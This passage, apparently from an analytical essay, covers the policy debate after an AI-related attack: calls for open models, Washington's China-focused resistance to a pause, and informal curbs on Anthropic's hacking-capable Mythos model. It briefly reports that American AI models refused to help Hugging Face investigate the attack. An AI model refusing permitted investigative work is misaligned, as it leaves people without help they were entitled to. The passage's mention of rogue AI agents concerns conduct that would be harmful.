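The attack also gave support to people with quite different remedies, as Birkland would expect. Hugging Face's chief executive argued for unrestricted open models, because American models had refused to help his company investigate and it had turned to a Chinese one. Robert Trager, an Oxford specialist in AI governance, expected governments to restrict open models. A company that sells identity checks called for better online credentials. Each could cite the attack, so the warners' having expected something like it did not settle what to do next.

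The Trump administration's objection is mainly about China. Trump has called fears about AI a "hoax" and says that companies will police themselves. At Hawley's hearing, Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, said that China would not pause if the United States did, and the Democrat Gary Peters shared her concern. Ruben Gallego, another Democrat, doubted that the Chinese government, which restricts the internet so tightly, would let rogue agents operate freely. A person's record of predicting AI progress does little to show how the Chinese government would respond to an American pause.

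The administration had already begun to act before July. Officials took more interest in safety after Anthropic announced Mythos and its hacking ability in April. In June they briefly imposed export controls on Anthropic's models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 Sol. Seeing what a model could do had apparently persuaded them, which years of predictions had not done. They acted through informal pressure on companies while denying that they were running a licensing system.

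Kokotajlo told senators that if the companies are serious about slowing down, the trend in progress towards automated AI research at Anthropic and OpenAI will bend downwards. Outsiders would probably need the companies' internal measurements to check this.
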